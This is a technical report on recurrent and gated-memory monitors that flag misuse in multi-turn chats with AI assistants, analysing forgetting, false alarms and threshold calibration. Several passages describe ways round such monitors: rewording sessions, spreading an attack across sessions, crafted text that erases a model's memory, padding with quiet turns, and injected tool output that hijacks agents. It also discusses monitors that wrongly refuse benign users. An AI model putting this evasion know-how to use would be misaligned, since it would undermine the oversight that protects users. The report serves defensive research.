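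The choice of conversations can matter even more. Qwen3Guard had an AUROC above 0.99 in the tests by Mishra and colleagues but caught only 36% of the attacks in DeepContext's test. The two tests may have used different sizes of the model, and AUROC measures ranking, while the 36% is recall at a fixed threshold. Still, either result alone would lead a reader to badly misjudge how well a full-transcript guardrail competes with a gated memory.

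## What happens when the memory forgets too much?

A monitor with a gated memory can lose the remark about the former partner in several ways. The remark can fade a little at every harmless turn, or one message can open the gates wide and replace it. It can stay in the hidden state but become impossible to separate from everything else there. Or the man can close the chat and ask for the address in a new one, where the monitor starts with an empty state. The final score is too low in every case, but a fix for one kind of loss may not help with another.

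### Fading over many harmless turns

State-space models tend to favour recent input, a tendency known as recency bias. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models*, prove that a single layer must have it. They measure influence as the change in a later output when an earlier input changes slightly. If every keep factor lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the current input, then

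```
influence of input s on output t ≤ C × a_max^(t - s)
```

Here a_max is the layer's largest keep factor and C is a constant. When a_max is 0.99 per token, the bound falls to 37% of C after 100 tokens and to under 0.005% after 1,000. The theorem still allows longer memories, since at 0.9999, 79% could survive six turns of 400 tokens. In Mamba models of several sizes, a token's influence fell exponentially with distance both before and during training, so the training text alone can't explain the bias toward recent tokens.

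Wang and colleagues also tested how well a 7-billion-parameter Mamba model and a transformer of similar size could find a statement in a long document. The Mamba model did worse when the statement came near the beginning, while the position made little difference to the transformer's performance. In another test, networks classified images read as sequences of 1,024 pixels. The table shows their accuracy, including that of H3, an older state-space model, when noise replaced 32 pixels at either end.

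| Network | No noise | First 32 pixels | Last 32 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 67.4% | 65.8% | 12.6% |
| H3 | 65.4% | 65.4% | 56.9% |
| Transformer | 58.0% | 44.7% | 53.5% |

Guessing would score 10%. Mamba barely used the first pixels, which is consistent with its memory of them fading. Its collapse when there was noise in the last pixels may also be due to overwriting, since noise can open the gates. H3 has the same recency bias but did not collapse.

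Adding layers extends a network's reach, but only up to a point. With training texts of 2,048 tokens, Mamba models with more than 48 layers did worse than one with 16. Wang and colleagues attribute this to over-smoothing. A memory that averages its inputs has similar contents from one token to the next, and each additional layer averages them again.

Their remedy, polarisation, fixes one coordinate's keep factor at 1 and another's at 0. The first coordinate never fades, and the second holds only the current token, so it stays distinct. They tested polarisation on recalling which value belonged to which key. The table gives accuracy in percent.

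| Network | 64 pairs | 128 pairs | 256 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 2 layers | 98.4 | 81.8 | 36.0 |
| Standard, 4 layers | 99.2 | 82.1 | 33.5 |
| Keep factor of 1 added, 2 layers | 99.8 | 94.7 | 56.4 |
| Keep factors of 1 and 0 added, 4 layers | 99.9 | 98.8 | 81.6 |

The remedy wouldn't work unchanged in a GRU, because a coordinate with a keep factor of 1 would never store anything. The recall task also has no benign conversations, so it can't show how many false alarms a coordinate that never fades would cause.

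### One message that replaces the rest

A single turn with a write strength of 0.95 erases as much of the memory as 58 turns at 0.05. An ordinary message can cause this much erasure if the gate wasn't trained to stay closed for it. Someone can also craft text that makes a state-space model lose earlier content.

*CLASP* (Le Mercier, Demeester and Develder, March 2026) describes a detector for such text. The detector runs a document through a separate Mamba model before any other language model reads it. Each of the Mamba model's 64 blocks outputs 5,120 numbers per token. On malicious tokens, these outputs increase sharply in overall size, and a few positions become unusually active. The detector reads 13 of those positions in selected blocks and adds summary statistics, such as the mean and maximum, from 26 blocks. XGBoost, a classifier that combines many small decision trees, then labels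 each token as malicious or benign.

Le Mercier and colleagues tested CLASP on 2,483 résumés in three versions: unchanged, with malicious strings inserted, and with harmless strings of similar form inserted in the same places. The harmless strings keep the classifier from succeeding just by detecting an insertion. On new résumés with familiar strings, CLASP's F1 score was 95.9% for tokens and 99.3% for whole documents.

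CLASP performed worse on unfamiliar patterns. Le Mercier and colleagues sorted their 15 malicious strings into three groups by structure and withheld one group at a time from training. Document-level F1 averaged 91.6% across the withheld groups and was 82.2% for the hardest one. The precision and recall for that group imply that CLASP flagged about 9% of the documents without malicious text, compared with 0.4% in the test with familiar strings. These results are somewhat generous, because Le Mercier and colleagues report each test at its own best threshold, and a live service can't tune its threshold to a pattern that nobody has seen.

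CLASP processes 1,032 tokens per second, so it would add about 0.4 seconds to a 400-token turn. It was tested only on résumés, and no attacker in the tests tried to evade it. It also doesn't look for innocent messages that happen to open a monitor's gates. A developer could find those messages by recording the gate values, and could save the old state before any turn that erases most of it. A copy of DeepContext's state would take up about 25 kilobytes.

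Without such a copy, closing the gate afterwards doesn't bring the remark back. In *Regularity and Stability Properties of Selective SSMs with Discontinuous Gating*, Zubić and Scaramuzza (2025) prove a related result that they call irreversible forgetting. Once part of the state stores no energy, in a mathematical sense, no later gate setting can make it affect the output again. The proof assumes that one measure of energy works for every possible gate sequence. They call this a strong condition and don't claim that every Mamba model meets it.

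### More than the state can separate

Information can also become unusable without fading. Suppose one coordinate rises by 0.4 when a user mentions a wish for no contact, and by the same amount when he mentions a quarrel over football tickets. A later value of 0.4 doesn't show which he mentioned. Raising the keep factor makes this overlap worse, because more old items stay in the same space.

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, prove that no model with a fixed-size state can copy arbitrarily long inputs, by counting. A memory of 8 bits has 256 possible states, while 26 letters form 17,576 strings of length three. Once the model has read a string, its answer depends only on its state, so it can give at most 256 different answers. It therefore copies at most 1.5% of the strings correctly. For strings of length L from an alphabet of D symbols, the general rule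 is

```
share copied correctly ≤ number of possible states / D^L
```

Most monitors are far from this limit. DeepContext's 6,144 numbers, at 32 bits each, could in principle store about 12,600 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, or 31 turns of 400 tokens. A monitor also needs to store much less than a full copy of the conversation. If only twenty yes-or-no facts about the past could change how it should read the next message, 20 bits would be enough.

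Trained networks use their memory much less efficiently than that. Jelassi and colleagues trained Mamba and LSTM models to copy strings of up to 50 tokens, and accuracy dropped to zero almost as soon as the strings exceeded that length. Polarisation is further evidence of this inefficiency, because it raised recall without enlarging the state. For a monitor, learning what to store is probably harder than finding room for it.

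### A new session

A monitor that clears its state when a chat ends retains nothing across sessions, whatever its gates do. In *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, Azarafrooz (2026) tested what a judge gains by remembering across sessions. The test had 26 attacks, each spread over about 24 sessions, and 28 benign histories, half of which resembled attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged either each session alone, the full log of all sessions, or a buffer of up to 50 entries chosen by a ranking rule. In a second version of the test, another model reworded suspicious sessions to get them past the judge that reads one session at a time.

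| What the judge reads | Attacks caught | Caught after rewording | False alarms, ordinary | False alarms, lookalikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Full log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Buffer | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

The full log contains everything in the buffer, but the judge caught fewer attacks and raised more false alarms when it read the full log. This fits the dilution that other studies found in long transcripts. However, the judge also received a different prompt with the buffer, so the selection may not explain the whole difference. Azarafrooz, of the company Intrinsec AI, presents the test as a first look and advises against using it for fine rankings.

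### Testing recall at growing distances

A lag test measures forgetting directly. The developer places increasing numbers of benign turns between the revealing remark and the final question and records the monitor's recall at each distance. Each conversation also needs a harmless version without the remark, as the one-number memory from the start of this report shows. The table uses that memory's 95% keep factor and 0.80 alarm threshold.

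| Benign turns in between | Score with the remark | Score of the twin | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 1.04 | 0.84 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 1.16 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| 40 | 1.28 | 1.24 | 0.04 |

Recall is 100% at every distance, but at distances of ten turns or more, the twin also triggers the alarm. After forty turns, the memory retains almost nothing of the remark, and accumulated small talk triggers the alarm instead.

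The developer therefore has to set the threshold on ordinary chats of similar length before running the test. The fixed rule that Mishra and colleagues tested flagged all 120 ordinary chats in a sample when its threshold came from one collection of conversations, but none of about 1,000 when its thresholds came from another.

The type of filler can help identify the cause. If the memory fades steadily, the difference shrinks with the number of turns. A sudden drop after one message suggests overwriting. If crowding is the cause, twenty different topics should do more harm than twenty versions of the toast joke. A reset removes the difference at once, even with no filler.

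Developers should run the test on each monitor separately, because averages can hide failures. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) varied records of AI agents at work from 2 to 64 turns and stated the crucial value at the midpoint. Average accuracy across seven language models acting as monitors declined smoothly as the records grew longer. But two of the monitors were nearly perfect on short records and barely better than chance on long ones, and nothing in their short-record results predicted the drop. On control records that lacked the information needed to decide the case, accuracy stayed between 49.6% and 50.3% at every length, which shows that the test itself didn't give the answer away.

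### Tracing the final score back to each turn

A per-turn sensitivity test shows which parts of the conversation still affect the result. The developer calculates how much the final score would change if the embedding of one turn changed slightly. This is the influence measure from the recency proof, applied to the monitor's score. One backward pass through the network gives the values for all turns. In the invented conversation, turn two should have much more influence than turns three to seven. In DeepContext, the latest message may have high influence regardless, because its embedding bypasses the memory.

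The test can miss a turn's influence when a squeezing function has levelled off, because a slight change then has no effect even if removing the whole turn would. The developer should therefore also replace turn two with small talk and score the conversation again.

Multiplying the keep factors between turn two and turn eight looks like a shortcut. In a single Mamba memory layer the product is exact, because the gates don't depend on the memory. In a GRU, changing the memory also changes the next gates and the next candidate. The state-gated memory from Zattra and colleagues shows the effect with one coordinate. With A = −1 its update is h_t = (1 − g_t) h_(t-1) + g_t x_t, where g_t = σ(v h_(t-1) + b). Differentiating gives

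```
effect of old memory on new = (1 - g_t) + g_t (1 - g_t) v (x_t - h_(t-1))
```

The first term is the keep factor. The second term appears because changing the memory also changes the gate. The table uses the earlier weights, v = 8 and b = −3.

| Old memory | New message | Keep factor | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | Toast joke (0) | 0.14 | −0.44 |
| 0.60 | Address question (1) | 0.14 | 0.53 |
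| 0.30 | Address question (1) | 0.65 | 1.93 |

In the first row, a slightly more worrying memory opens the gate further to the joke, so the memory ends up less worrying. In the last row, a small difference between two histories almost doubles, although judging by the keep factor, it should shrink by a third. These errors multiply over several turns.

In a full GRU, the old state also passes through the candidate, and coordinates affect one another. Can, Krishnamurthy and Schwab (2020) derive the complete formula in *Gating creates slow modes and controls phase-space complexity in GRUs and LSTMs*, using z for the keep factor. They also calculate how quickly patterns across many coordinates grow or shrink in a large GRU with random weights and a nearly empty state. With a keep factor of 0.95, half-open reset gates and fairly strong weights (a scale of 3 in their notation), each step multiplies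 these patterns by factors ranging from 0.875 to 1.025. Some patterns therefore halve in about five turns while others grow, although the gates alone imply a half-life of 13.5 turns for all of them. A trained monitor will behave differently, but we can't tell how from its gate values alone.

### What the remedies cost in false alarms

Slow units are the simplest protection against fading, but they preserve mistakes as long as they preserve evidence. With a write strength of 0.01, a coordinate has a half-life of 69 turns. Suppose 1% of benign turns wrongly write a strong signal. Late in a long conversation, the chance that at least one such mistake remains at half strength or more is about 2% with a half-life of two turns, 13% with 13.5 turns and 50% with 69.

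A lower bound on the forget gate limits how much any single message can erase. Qin, Yang and Zhong (2023), in *Hierarchically Gated Recurrent Neural Network for Sequence Modeling*, compute the keep factor as

```
keep factor = γ + (1 - γ) × μ
```

μ is an ordinary gate between 0 and 1, and γ is a learned minimum that is the same for every message. The minimum is zero in the first layer, so that layer can follow short-term changes, and rises towards the top. It stays below 1 even there, so the network can still forget. With four layers and equal steps, the minimums would be 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75.

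Qin and colleagues say that the bound also makes gates easier to train by keeping μ away from saturation, and *HGRN2* (2024) repeats the point. The gain is smaller than it sounds, because the bound reduces how far training must move the gate input but doesn't make the training steps larger. To keep 99% in the top layer, μ needs to be only 0.96, which takes a gate input of 3.2 instead of 4.6. But the factor 1 − γ also scales down every correction to μ, so the keep factor's slope is 0.0096, slightly below the 0.0099 of an ordinary gate.

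If the keep factor were at least 0.9 per turn, at least 53% of the remark's direct signal would survive six turns, whatever the messages contained. But a false signal of 0.8 would also take at least 20 turns to fall below 0.1 if later turns added nothing to the coordinate. Qin and colleagues tie the write strength to the keep factor, as in a GRU, so no message could replace more than 10% of the memory. The minimum that protects the remark from being overwritten would therefore make it hard to store in one turn. Qin and colleagues' network nearly matched a transformer at predicting text, but they didn't test it as a monitor.

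Corll's formula keeps the highest message score for the whole conversation, so this peak doesn't fade or get overwritten. The benign conversations it flagged, about 1.2% of the total, included role play, creative writing and discussions of what AI can do. One isolated match isn't enough to trigger an alarm, and the formula flagged none of 60 test conversations with a single suspicious message. But a mistaken match of weight 0.5 keeps the conversation within 0.2 of the threshold until it ends. The peak also doesn't record what the user wrote, so it can't be used to connect a wish for no contact with a later question about an address.

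A monitor can make that connection with a separate written log. An entry such as "former partner has asked for no contact" doesn't fade, stays distinct from other entries and can be kept after a session ends. If the two make up, the monitor can correct the entry. The nearest evidence on false alarms comes from Azarafrooz's buffer, which raised none on 14 ordinary histories and three on 14 lookalikes. With so few histories, the true false-alarm rate for lookalikes could be from about 5% to 50%.

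A log of limited size still needs a rule for which messages to keep. The buffer missed one reworded attack that the full log caught, which Azarafrooz attributes to the softened messages no longer ranking high enough to stay in. A rule that keeps only suspicious-looking messages would probably also leave out the man's remark in turn two.

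## What happens when the memory keeps too much or reacts too strongly?

A monitor that permanently retains the remark about the former partner also retains its own mistakes. Suppose a crime writer asks how a burglar would open a sash window and then, after twenty turns about dialogue and commas, asks how quickly the police respond to a burglar alarm. Both questions are ambiguous, and each produces a candidate value of 0.8 for a GRU coordinate. The monitor raises an alert when that coordinate exceeds 0.45. The turns in between have a candidate value of 0. The table shows three settings of the gate.

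| Gate | After the first question | Twenty turns later | After the second question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes 0.4, then fades by 10% per turn | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.34 |
| Writes 0.4, then fades by 1% per turn | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| Writes 0.9, then fades by 10% per turn | 0.72 | 0.09 | 0.73 |

The first gate raises no alarm. The second gate's memory fades too slowly, so two weak signals from different parts of the conversation together trigger an alarm. The third overreacts and raises the alarm on the first question alone. Faster fading would fix the second gate but not the third, because the third raises its alarm before any fading can happen.

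Crowding is a separate fault. The previous section showed how it can hide evidence, but it can also cause a false alarm when a mixture of overlapping items produces too high a reading.

### What an alarm is worth when attacks are rare

DeepContext's recall of 83% and implied false positive rate of 3.5% look good on a test set where one conversation in five is an attack. The table applies the same two rates to services where attacks are rarer. The last column gives the false positive rate at which half of all alarms would be correct.

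| Attacks | Alarms that are right | False positive rate needed for half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 19% | 0.84% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.3% | 0.083% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 0.0083% |

When one conversation in 1,000 is an attack, the monitor flags about 42 benign conversations for every attack it catches. Raising recall to 100% would barely change this ratio, so improving it depends almost entirely on lowering the false positive rate.

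A low false positive rate is also hard to demonstrate. DeepContext's test included 800 benign conversations. Even if DeepContext had flagged none of them, its true false positive rate could still have been as high as 0.37% at 95% confidence. At that rate, only about 18% of alarms would be correct if one conversation in 1,000 were an attack. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.083% would take about 3,600 benign conversations with no false alarms.

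Long conversations make the problem worse because the monitor has more chances to be wrong. With independent errors, the 1% rate per turn that flags 18% of twenty-turn conversations flags 39% of fifty-turn ones. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives this formula and also the limits that hold without independence. With p for the false alarm rate per turn and n for the number of turns,

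```
independent errors:   share flagged = 1 - (1 - p)^n
any errors:           p ≤ share flagged ≤ n p
```

If 1% of turns raise a false alarm, between 1% and 20% of twenty-turn conversations will contain at least one, depending partly on the memory. If one bad update keeps the score above the threshold for ten turns, it produces ten false alarms in the same conversation. At a per-turn rate of 1%, only about one turn in 1,000 then starts a new false alarm, and about 2% of twenty-turn conversations are affected. The per-turn rate can therefore make a slow memory look worse than the per-conversation rate does, although the people it flags stay flagged for longer. If errors are independent, keeping false alarms to 1% of twenty-turn conversations requires a per-turn rate of 0.05%.

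### Who gets flagged

False alarms affect some users more than others. DeepContext reports them in function-calling sessions, and Corll's formula wrongly flagged role play and creative writing. People who study or defend against harmful activity are also at risk because they share vocabulary with attackers.

Shen and colleagues describe a three-turn conversation about the sociology of cross-border drug trafficking that three monitors each blocked at a different turn. Qwen3Guard blocked the opening question. GPT-5.2 blocked the second turn when it read only the user's messages, and the third when it also read the assistant's replies.

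The conversation comes from the Multi-Turn Intent Dataset (MTID), whose benign conversations all resemble attacks involving chemistry or cybersecurity. GPT-5.2 wrongly blocked 35% of them when it read only the user's messages and 17% when it also read the assistant's replies. However, with the replies included, it missed 79% of attacks instead of 41%, so it may just have become more lenient. Another general model, GPT-OSS-120B, blocked 98% of the benign conversations when prompted to work out the user's intention.

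Monitors seem more likely to block benign conversations about unfamiliar subjects. A monitor that Shen and colleagues trained on chemistry blocked 2.6% of benign chemistry conversations, while one trained on cybersecurity blocked 26% of them. A monitor that has seen few medical conversations could similarly block a nurse who asks about toxic doses, but MTID has no separate medical category to test this.

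### Should one alarm end the conversation?

Some defences, such as THRD, refuse everything after their first refusal. The argument for this is that an attacker can otherwise reword a refused request and try again. Shen and colleagues found that repeated attempts worked when they tested their own monitor, TurnGate, against an automated attacker that could go back and try a different approach after a block. The attacker reached 26% of its harmful goals after one round of attempts and nearly 68% after five.

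A permanent refusal ends such attempts within one conversation, but the attacker can open a new one unless the service also tracks accounts. A benign user can also start a new conversation but loses the work in progress. Suppose a monitor has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm on each of twenty benign turns. If it refuses only the turns that trigger an alarm, it wrongly refuses 0.2 turns per conversation on average. If it refuses every turn from the first alarm on, the average is about 2.0, roughly ten times as many.

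There is also a statistical reason to count later benign turns. If one conversation in 1,000 is an attack, a conversation that DeepContext flags has about a 2.3% chance of being one. In the invented classifier from the section on how much to forget, a quiet turn is 0.79 times as probable under an attack as under benign use. Ten quiet turns after the alarm would therefore lower the chance to about 0.2%. With a permanent refusal, the assistant ignores this evidence, and the user can't provide more because the assistant has stopped answering.

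An attacker who knows that ten quiet turns clear the record can supply them, but having to do so before each further attempt slows him down without locking out everyone else. A monitor could refuse only the message that triggered the alarm and let the score fade at the usual rate, so the score would still be high if he reworded the request in the next turn. Permanent refusal makes more sense where the harm is extreme and the alarm is very reliable, but an alarm with a 2.3% chance of being right is far from reliable.

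### When Mamba could not forget

Crowding became a known problem in state-space models in 2024, when Chen, Zhang and colleagues published *Stuffed Mamba*. They tested whether Mamba-2 models could find a five-digit pass-key in long filler text. All but the smallest model succeeded almost every time with up to 8,000 tokens. Beyond 16,000 tokens they did poorly or failed completely, even when the pass-key was close to the end. Fading can't explain the failures near the end, because a fading memory loses the oldest text first.

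Some of the memory hardly faded. Mamba-2 divides each layer's memory into blocks called heads. In one layer of the model with 370 million parameters, three of the first eight heads retained over 99.7% of the first token's signal after 8,000 tokens. At that rate, half of the signal would remain after about 1.8 million tokens.

Items stored under overlapping keys therefore pile up and distort one another. The table gives the typical error in reading the newest item when the keys are random lists of 128 numbers, the length Mamba-2 uses, and every item has size 1.

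| Older items in memory | Nothing fades | Items fade by 1% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 0.88 | 0.58 |
| 1,000 | 2.80 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 8.84 | 0.62 |

With random keys and no fading, the error in recalling an item is as large as the item itself once the memory holds 128 older items, and it keeps growing. Fading makes the error level off. Trained keys overlap less than random ones, but the error will eventually grow too large in any memory that keeps everything.

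Chen and colleagues confirmed the diagnosis by forcing the models to forget, without retraining them. One method multiplied every keep factor by 0.9999 and every write by 0.75. The first change alone leaves about 45% of an item after 8,000 tokens. The method improved predictions on long texts but made them worse on short ones.

Their other method removes everything older than the last r tokens by subtracting what is left of the earlier state:

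```
recent memory = h_t - (retention over the last r tokens) × h_(t-r)
```

If the memory held 0.5 ten tokens ago, has retained 60% of that value and now holds 0.9, the last ten tokens contributed 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. This subtraction is exact in Mamba-2 but not in a GRU, where the old content also affects later gates and candidates.

Chen and colleagues trace the failure to training texts that were too short for the size of the state. If everything fits into memory, the model can predict well without forgetting. They trained a 370-million-parameter model from scratch on sequences of 512 tokens. Early in training, the model could find pass-keys in longer texts. With more training, it improved on texts of up to 512 tokens but got worse on longer ones, as if it had overfitted to short texts.

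They then looked for the shortest training length at which models of different sizes learned to forget. A model passed if, over a million tokens, its prediction error never rose above twice its maximum within the training length. The minimum length T grew in a straight line with the state size N:

```
T = 5.172 N - 4.469
```

If N is in millions of numbers and T in thousands of tokens, the line implies that the 370-million-parameter model, whose state has 12.9 million numbers, needs training texts of about 62,000 tokens. The line fits the data almost perfectly, but the data cover at most five model sizes. In these units, it also gives a negative length for the smallest model, so it can't be exact for models that small.

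The models learned to forget but could still remember over long distances. After further training on longer texts, the 370-million-parameter model found pass-keys in texts of 256,000 tokens almost every time. However, the filler text repeated the same few sentences, so the memory had little else to store, whereas a real conversation keeps adding new material.

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025) later proposed a different explanation and remedy. In *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, they argue that recurrent models fail on long texts because they reach states that never occurred in training. Their remedy, State Passing, starts most training sequences with the final state from an unrelated text instead of an empty memory. After 500 extra training steps with this method, about 0.1% of the original training, Mamba-2 models trained on 2,048-token sequences kept predicting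 well up to 128,000 tokens.

A small model repaired in this way had larger numbers in its state than the original at almost every position, so the state's overall size was not the problem. The starting states had to be realistic. Random numbers with the right average and spread worked for models with 370 and 780 million parameters, but not for one with 1.3 billion.

Chen and colleagues give the original training length of the public Mamba-2 models as 8,000 tokens, but the other paper, which Gu co-wrote, gives 2,048. The lower figure is probably right, because Gu helped design Mamba-2. If so, the models worked at up to about four times their training length before they failed.

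State Passing may suit language models better than monitors. Because the starting state comes from an unrelated text, the model learns that distant content rarely matters, and a monitor trained this way could learn to ignore turn two. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu got similar results by cutting long texts into pieces and starting each piece with the state left by the one before. A monitor's developer could do this with long conversations, so that each starting state comes from earlier in the same conversation.

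They also measured how much a model's output depends on old text by comparing its predictions with and without the early tokens. The original 1.3-billion-parameter model depended heavily on the very first tokens. A developer could check a monitor the same way by scoring long benign conversations in full and again without their first ten turns. If the full versions score much higher, the memory is keeping too much.

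### Labelling the turn at which harm becomes possible

Monitors overreact partly because of how their training data is labeled. If the labels only show that a conversation was an attack, the monitor doesn't learn to wait until the evidence is strong enough. TurnGate, the monitor built by Shen and colleagues, learns from a label for each turn. The key label marks the closure turn, the earliest turn at which the assistant's pending reply would give the user enough information to cause the harm. TurnGate reads the conversation and the pending reply, then either blocks the reply or sends it to the user.

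MTID starts from 400 harmful and 400 benign requests, divided equally between chemistry and cybersecurity. The benign requests use similar technical terms for safe purposes. An automated program developed each request into up to 20 conversations, which gave 8,000 harmful and 8,000 benign ones. For the harmful conversations, a language model judged after each reply whether the information was now sufficient. The closure turn is the first one where the model answered "yes", so the accuracy of these labels depends on the model's judgment.

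All the monitors in the table use Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, and differ only in their training. TurnGate adds reinforcement learning to the version in the third row. This training rewards it for blocking at the closure turn and for letting earlier turns through, and penalizes it for blocking too early, too late or in a benign conversation.

| Training | Benign conversations blocked | Attacks missed | Blocked early | Blocked at the closure turn |
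|---|---|---|---|---|
| One label per conversation | 39.1% | 8.9% | 62.9% | 28.2% |
| One label per turn | 7.0% | 73.8% | 9.8% | 16.3% |
| One label per turn, costly errors weighted more | 16.0% | 37.9% | 27.8% | 34.3% |
| TurnGate | 16.6% | 17.7% | 40.9% | 41.4% |

The monitor trained on whole conversations overreacts, as expected. It misses few attacks, but it blocks most attacks too early and also blocks 39% of the benign conversations. The monitor trained on plain turn labels underreacts. TurnGate balances the two errors much better. It stops more attacks than the version in the third row, but it blocks about two thirds of those additional attacks too early. It has learned better timing, but it also blocks more readily.

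The 16.6% figure means that about one in six people with a legitimate reason to discuss these subjects would be refused. It is not an estimate for ordinary traffic, because every benign conversation in MTID resembles an attack.

TurnGate re-reads the transcript and has no recurrent hidden state to gate, but its labels could also train a gated monitor. Training a GRU to raise its score at the closure turn, and to keep it low in the matching benign conversation, would encourage it to store early hints without immediately raising its score.

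### Rewarding a memory that stays the same

Sheng, Zhang and colleagues built GRU-Mem to answer questions about very long texts (*When to Memorize and When to Stop*, ICML 2026). It borrows the idea of an update gate and applies it to notes written in ordinary words. A language model reads one passage at a time, along with the question and its notes so far. It then writes "yes" or "no" to indicate whether the passage is useful, followed by a new version of the notes. After a "no", the program discards the new version and keeps the old notes word for word.

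This is the GRU's last equation with a write strength of either 0 or 1. It fully protects against useless passages, but a "yes" replaces all the notes, so the model has to copy everything it still needs into the new ones.

During training, the model receives a reward of 1 for each correct yes-or-no gating decision and −1 for each wrong one, in addition to rewards for the whole task. When Sheng and colleagues removed this reward, the model began to update its notes after passages that contained no evidence. The reward for a correct final answer apparently gives the model little incentive to leave its notes unchanged.

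On a task with 512,000 tokens of text, the notes kept by MemAgent, which rewrites them after every passage, soon reached their limit of 1,024 tokens, while GRU-Mem's grew much more slowly. Averaged over ten tasks, GRU-Mem's update gate raised accuracy from 67.6% to 79.5% for a model with 3 billion parameters, but only from 88.8% to 89.9% for one with 7 billion. On one of the ten tasks, the larger model did worse with the gate, at 67.5% instead of 75.8%. A stronger model may need the gate less because it already leaves out unneeded details.

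A second gate lets GRU-Mem stop reading once it has enough evidence, which made it up to four times as fast as MemAgent. A misuse monitor can't use that gate to declare a conversation safe, because an attack may begin in the next turn.

GRU-Mem also has an advantage over a monitor because it receives the question before it starts to read. The remark about the former partner contains no evidence of misuse when the man makes it. If a developer labelled each turn by what it reveals at that moment, training would reward the monitor for leaving the remark out of its memory. The developer would have to label the turns in hindsight, marking those that changed the meaning of a later one. Neither GRU-Mem nor TurnGate gates a recurrent hidden state, so neither shows how well such training would work in a GRU or a state-space model.

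### Setting the alarm threshold

A developer can limit false alarms without changing the memory by choosing the threshold on benign conversations. In a method Gao describes, the developer runs the monitor on each of m benign conversations and records only the conversation's highest score, which accounts for the monitor checking each conversation repeatedly. If the threshold is the highest of these m scores, the chance that the true false positive rate exceeds a limit α is at most (1 − α)^m. For 95% confidence, this chance must be no more than 5%.

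| Limit on the false positive rate | Benign conversations needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The conversations have to be independent, so twenty turns from one conversation count as one example. With more conversations, the developer can set a lower threshold, for example at the fifth-highest score, with the same confidence. The guarantee covers only false alarms, and a threshold that meets it may be so high that the monitor catches no misuse.

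Gao tested the method on monitors that read a language model's internal activations. One test used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide text in a tool's output to take over an AI agent. The agent attempted each task ten times, and a false alarm on any safe attempt counted against the task. One monitor ranked attempts very well, with an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it detected none of the 38 tasks in which an attack succeeded.

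The three main monitors raised false alarms on 18.7% to 20.0% of the benign cases, at thresholds meant to allow false alarms on only 10%. If the calibration and test tasks had been alike, a rate of 18.7% or higher would have had a probability of about 0.2%, so the two sets of tasks must have differed. A conversation monitor faces the same risk if its developer sets the threshold on short chats and users then have long ones.

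An average false-alarm rate can also hide higher rates for some groups. At the 5% setting, one monitor raised false alarms on 2.7% of all benign cases but on 14.3% of those in which the agent used Slack, a workplace messaging program. These figures rest on only two cases, so the exact rates are unreliable. But a service used by programmers, novelists and nurses should check the false-alarm rate for each group separately, and the table above then applies to each group.

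In another test, Gao had only 23 independent benign cases for calibration, too few even for a 10% limit. The method set no threshold and so raised no alarms. Reporting this as a false positive rate of zero would have been misleading.

### Drift as conversations get longer

A threshold that works at turn five may not work at turn fifty. No one has measured this directly in gated misuse monitors, but Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, measured a similar effect in language models tracking budgets, stocks and schedules. Each of the 100 turns in a conversation reported changes and asked a question with an exact answer. When three models could see the full history, their accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20, even in conversations whose questions never became harder.

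The models' accuracy over the whole conversation was 52 to 59 percentage points higher when they received a short, correct summary of the current state instead of the history. That summary came from an exact calculation, and a monitor has no equally reliable way to summarise a user's intentions. Şenol expects summaries written by a model to help less.

In a separate experiment with shorter conversations, GPT-4o-mini solved 90% of math problems when it received only the user's messages, but 69% when its own earlier replies stayed in the conversation. A monitor that re-reads its earlier verdicts could similarly stick to a first mistake. But all the models in these experiments were small or old by late 2026, and none of the tasks involved judging misuse.

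GPT-4o-mini's answers showed few signs of the failures. As its accuracy fell sharply in the long conversations, its repeated answers to the same question became slightly more alike in wording, and its reasoning stayed almost as coherent as before. A monitor's score can also be stable but wrong, so a stable score does not show that the memory is working.

A single conversation also contains too little information to reveal drift. Şenol calculates that if accuracy starts at 80%, a test on the last 20 turns can reliably detect only drops of about 24 percentage points or more. Combining 18 conversations lowers that threshold to about 5 points.

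To measure false alarms, a developer can pool far more conversations and doesn't need labels. When attacks are as rare as one in 1,000, almost every alarm is false, so the share of conversations that trigger an alarm at a given turn is close to the false alarm rate at that turn. By the same type of calculation, about 800 conversations that reach turn 40 would be enough to detect a rise in that turn's rate from 1% to 2%. The developer could then copy those conversations, reset the memory at turn 30 and rescore them. If the rate falls back to 1%, the extra alarms came from what the memory had kept.
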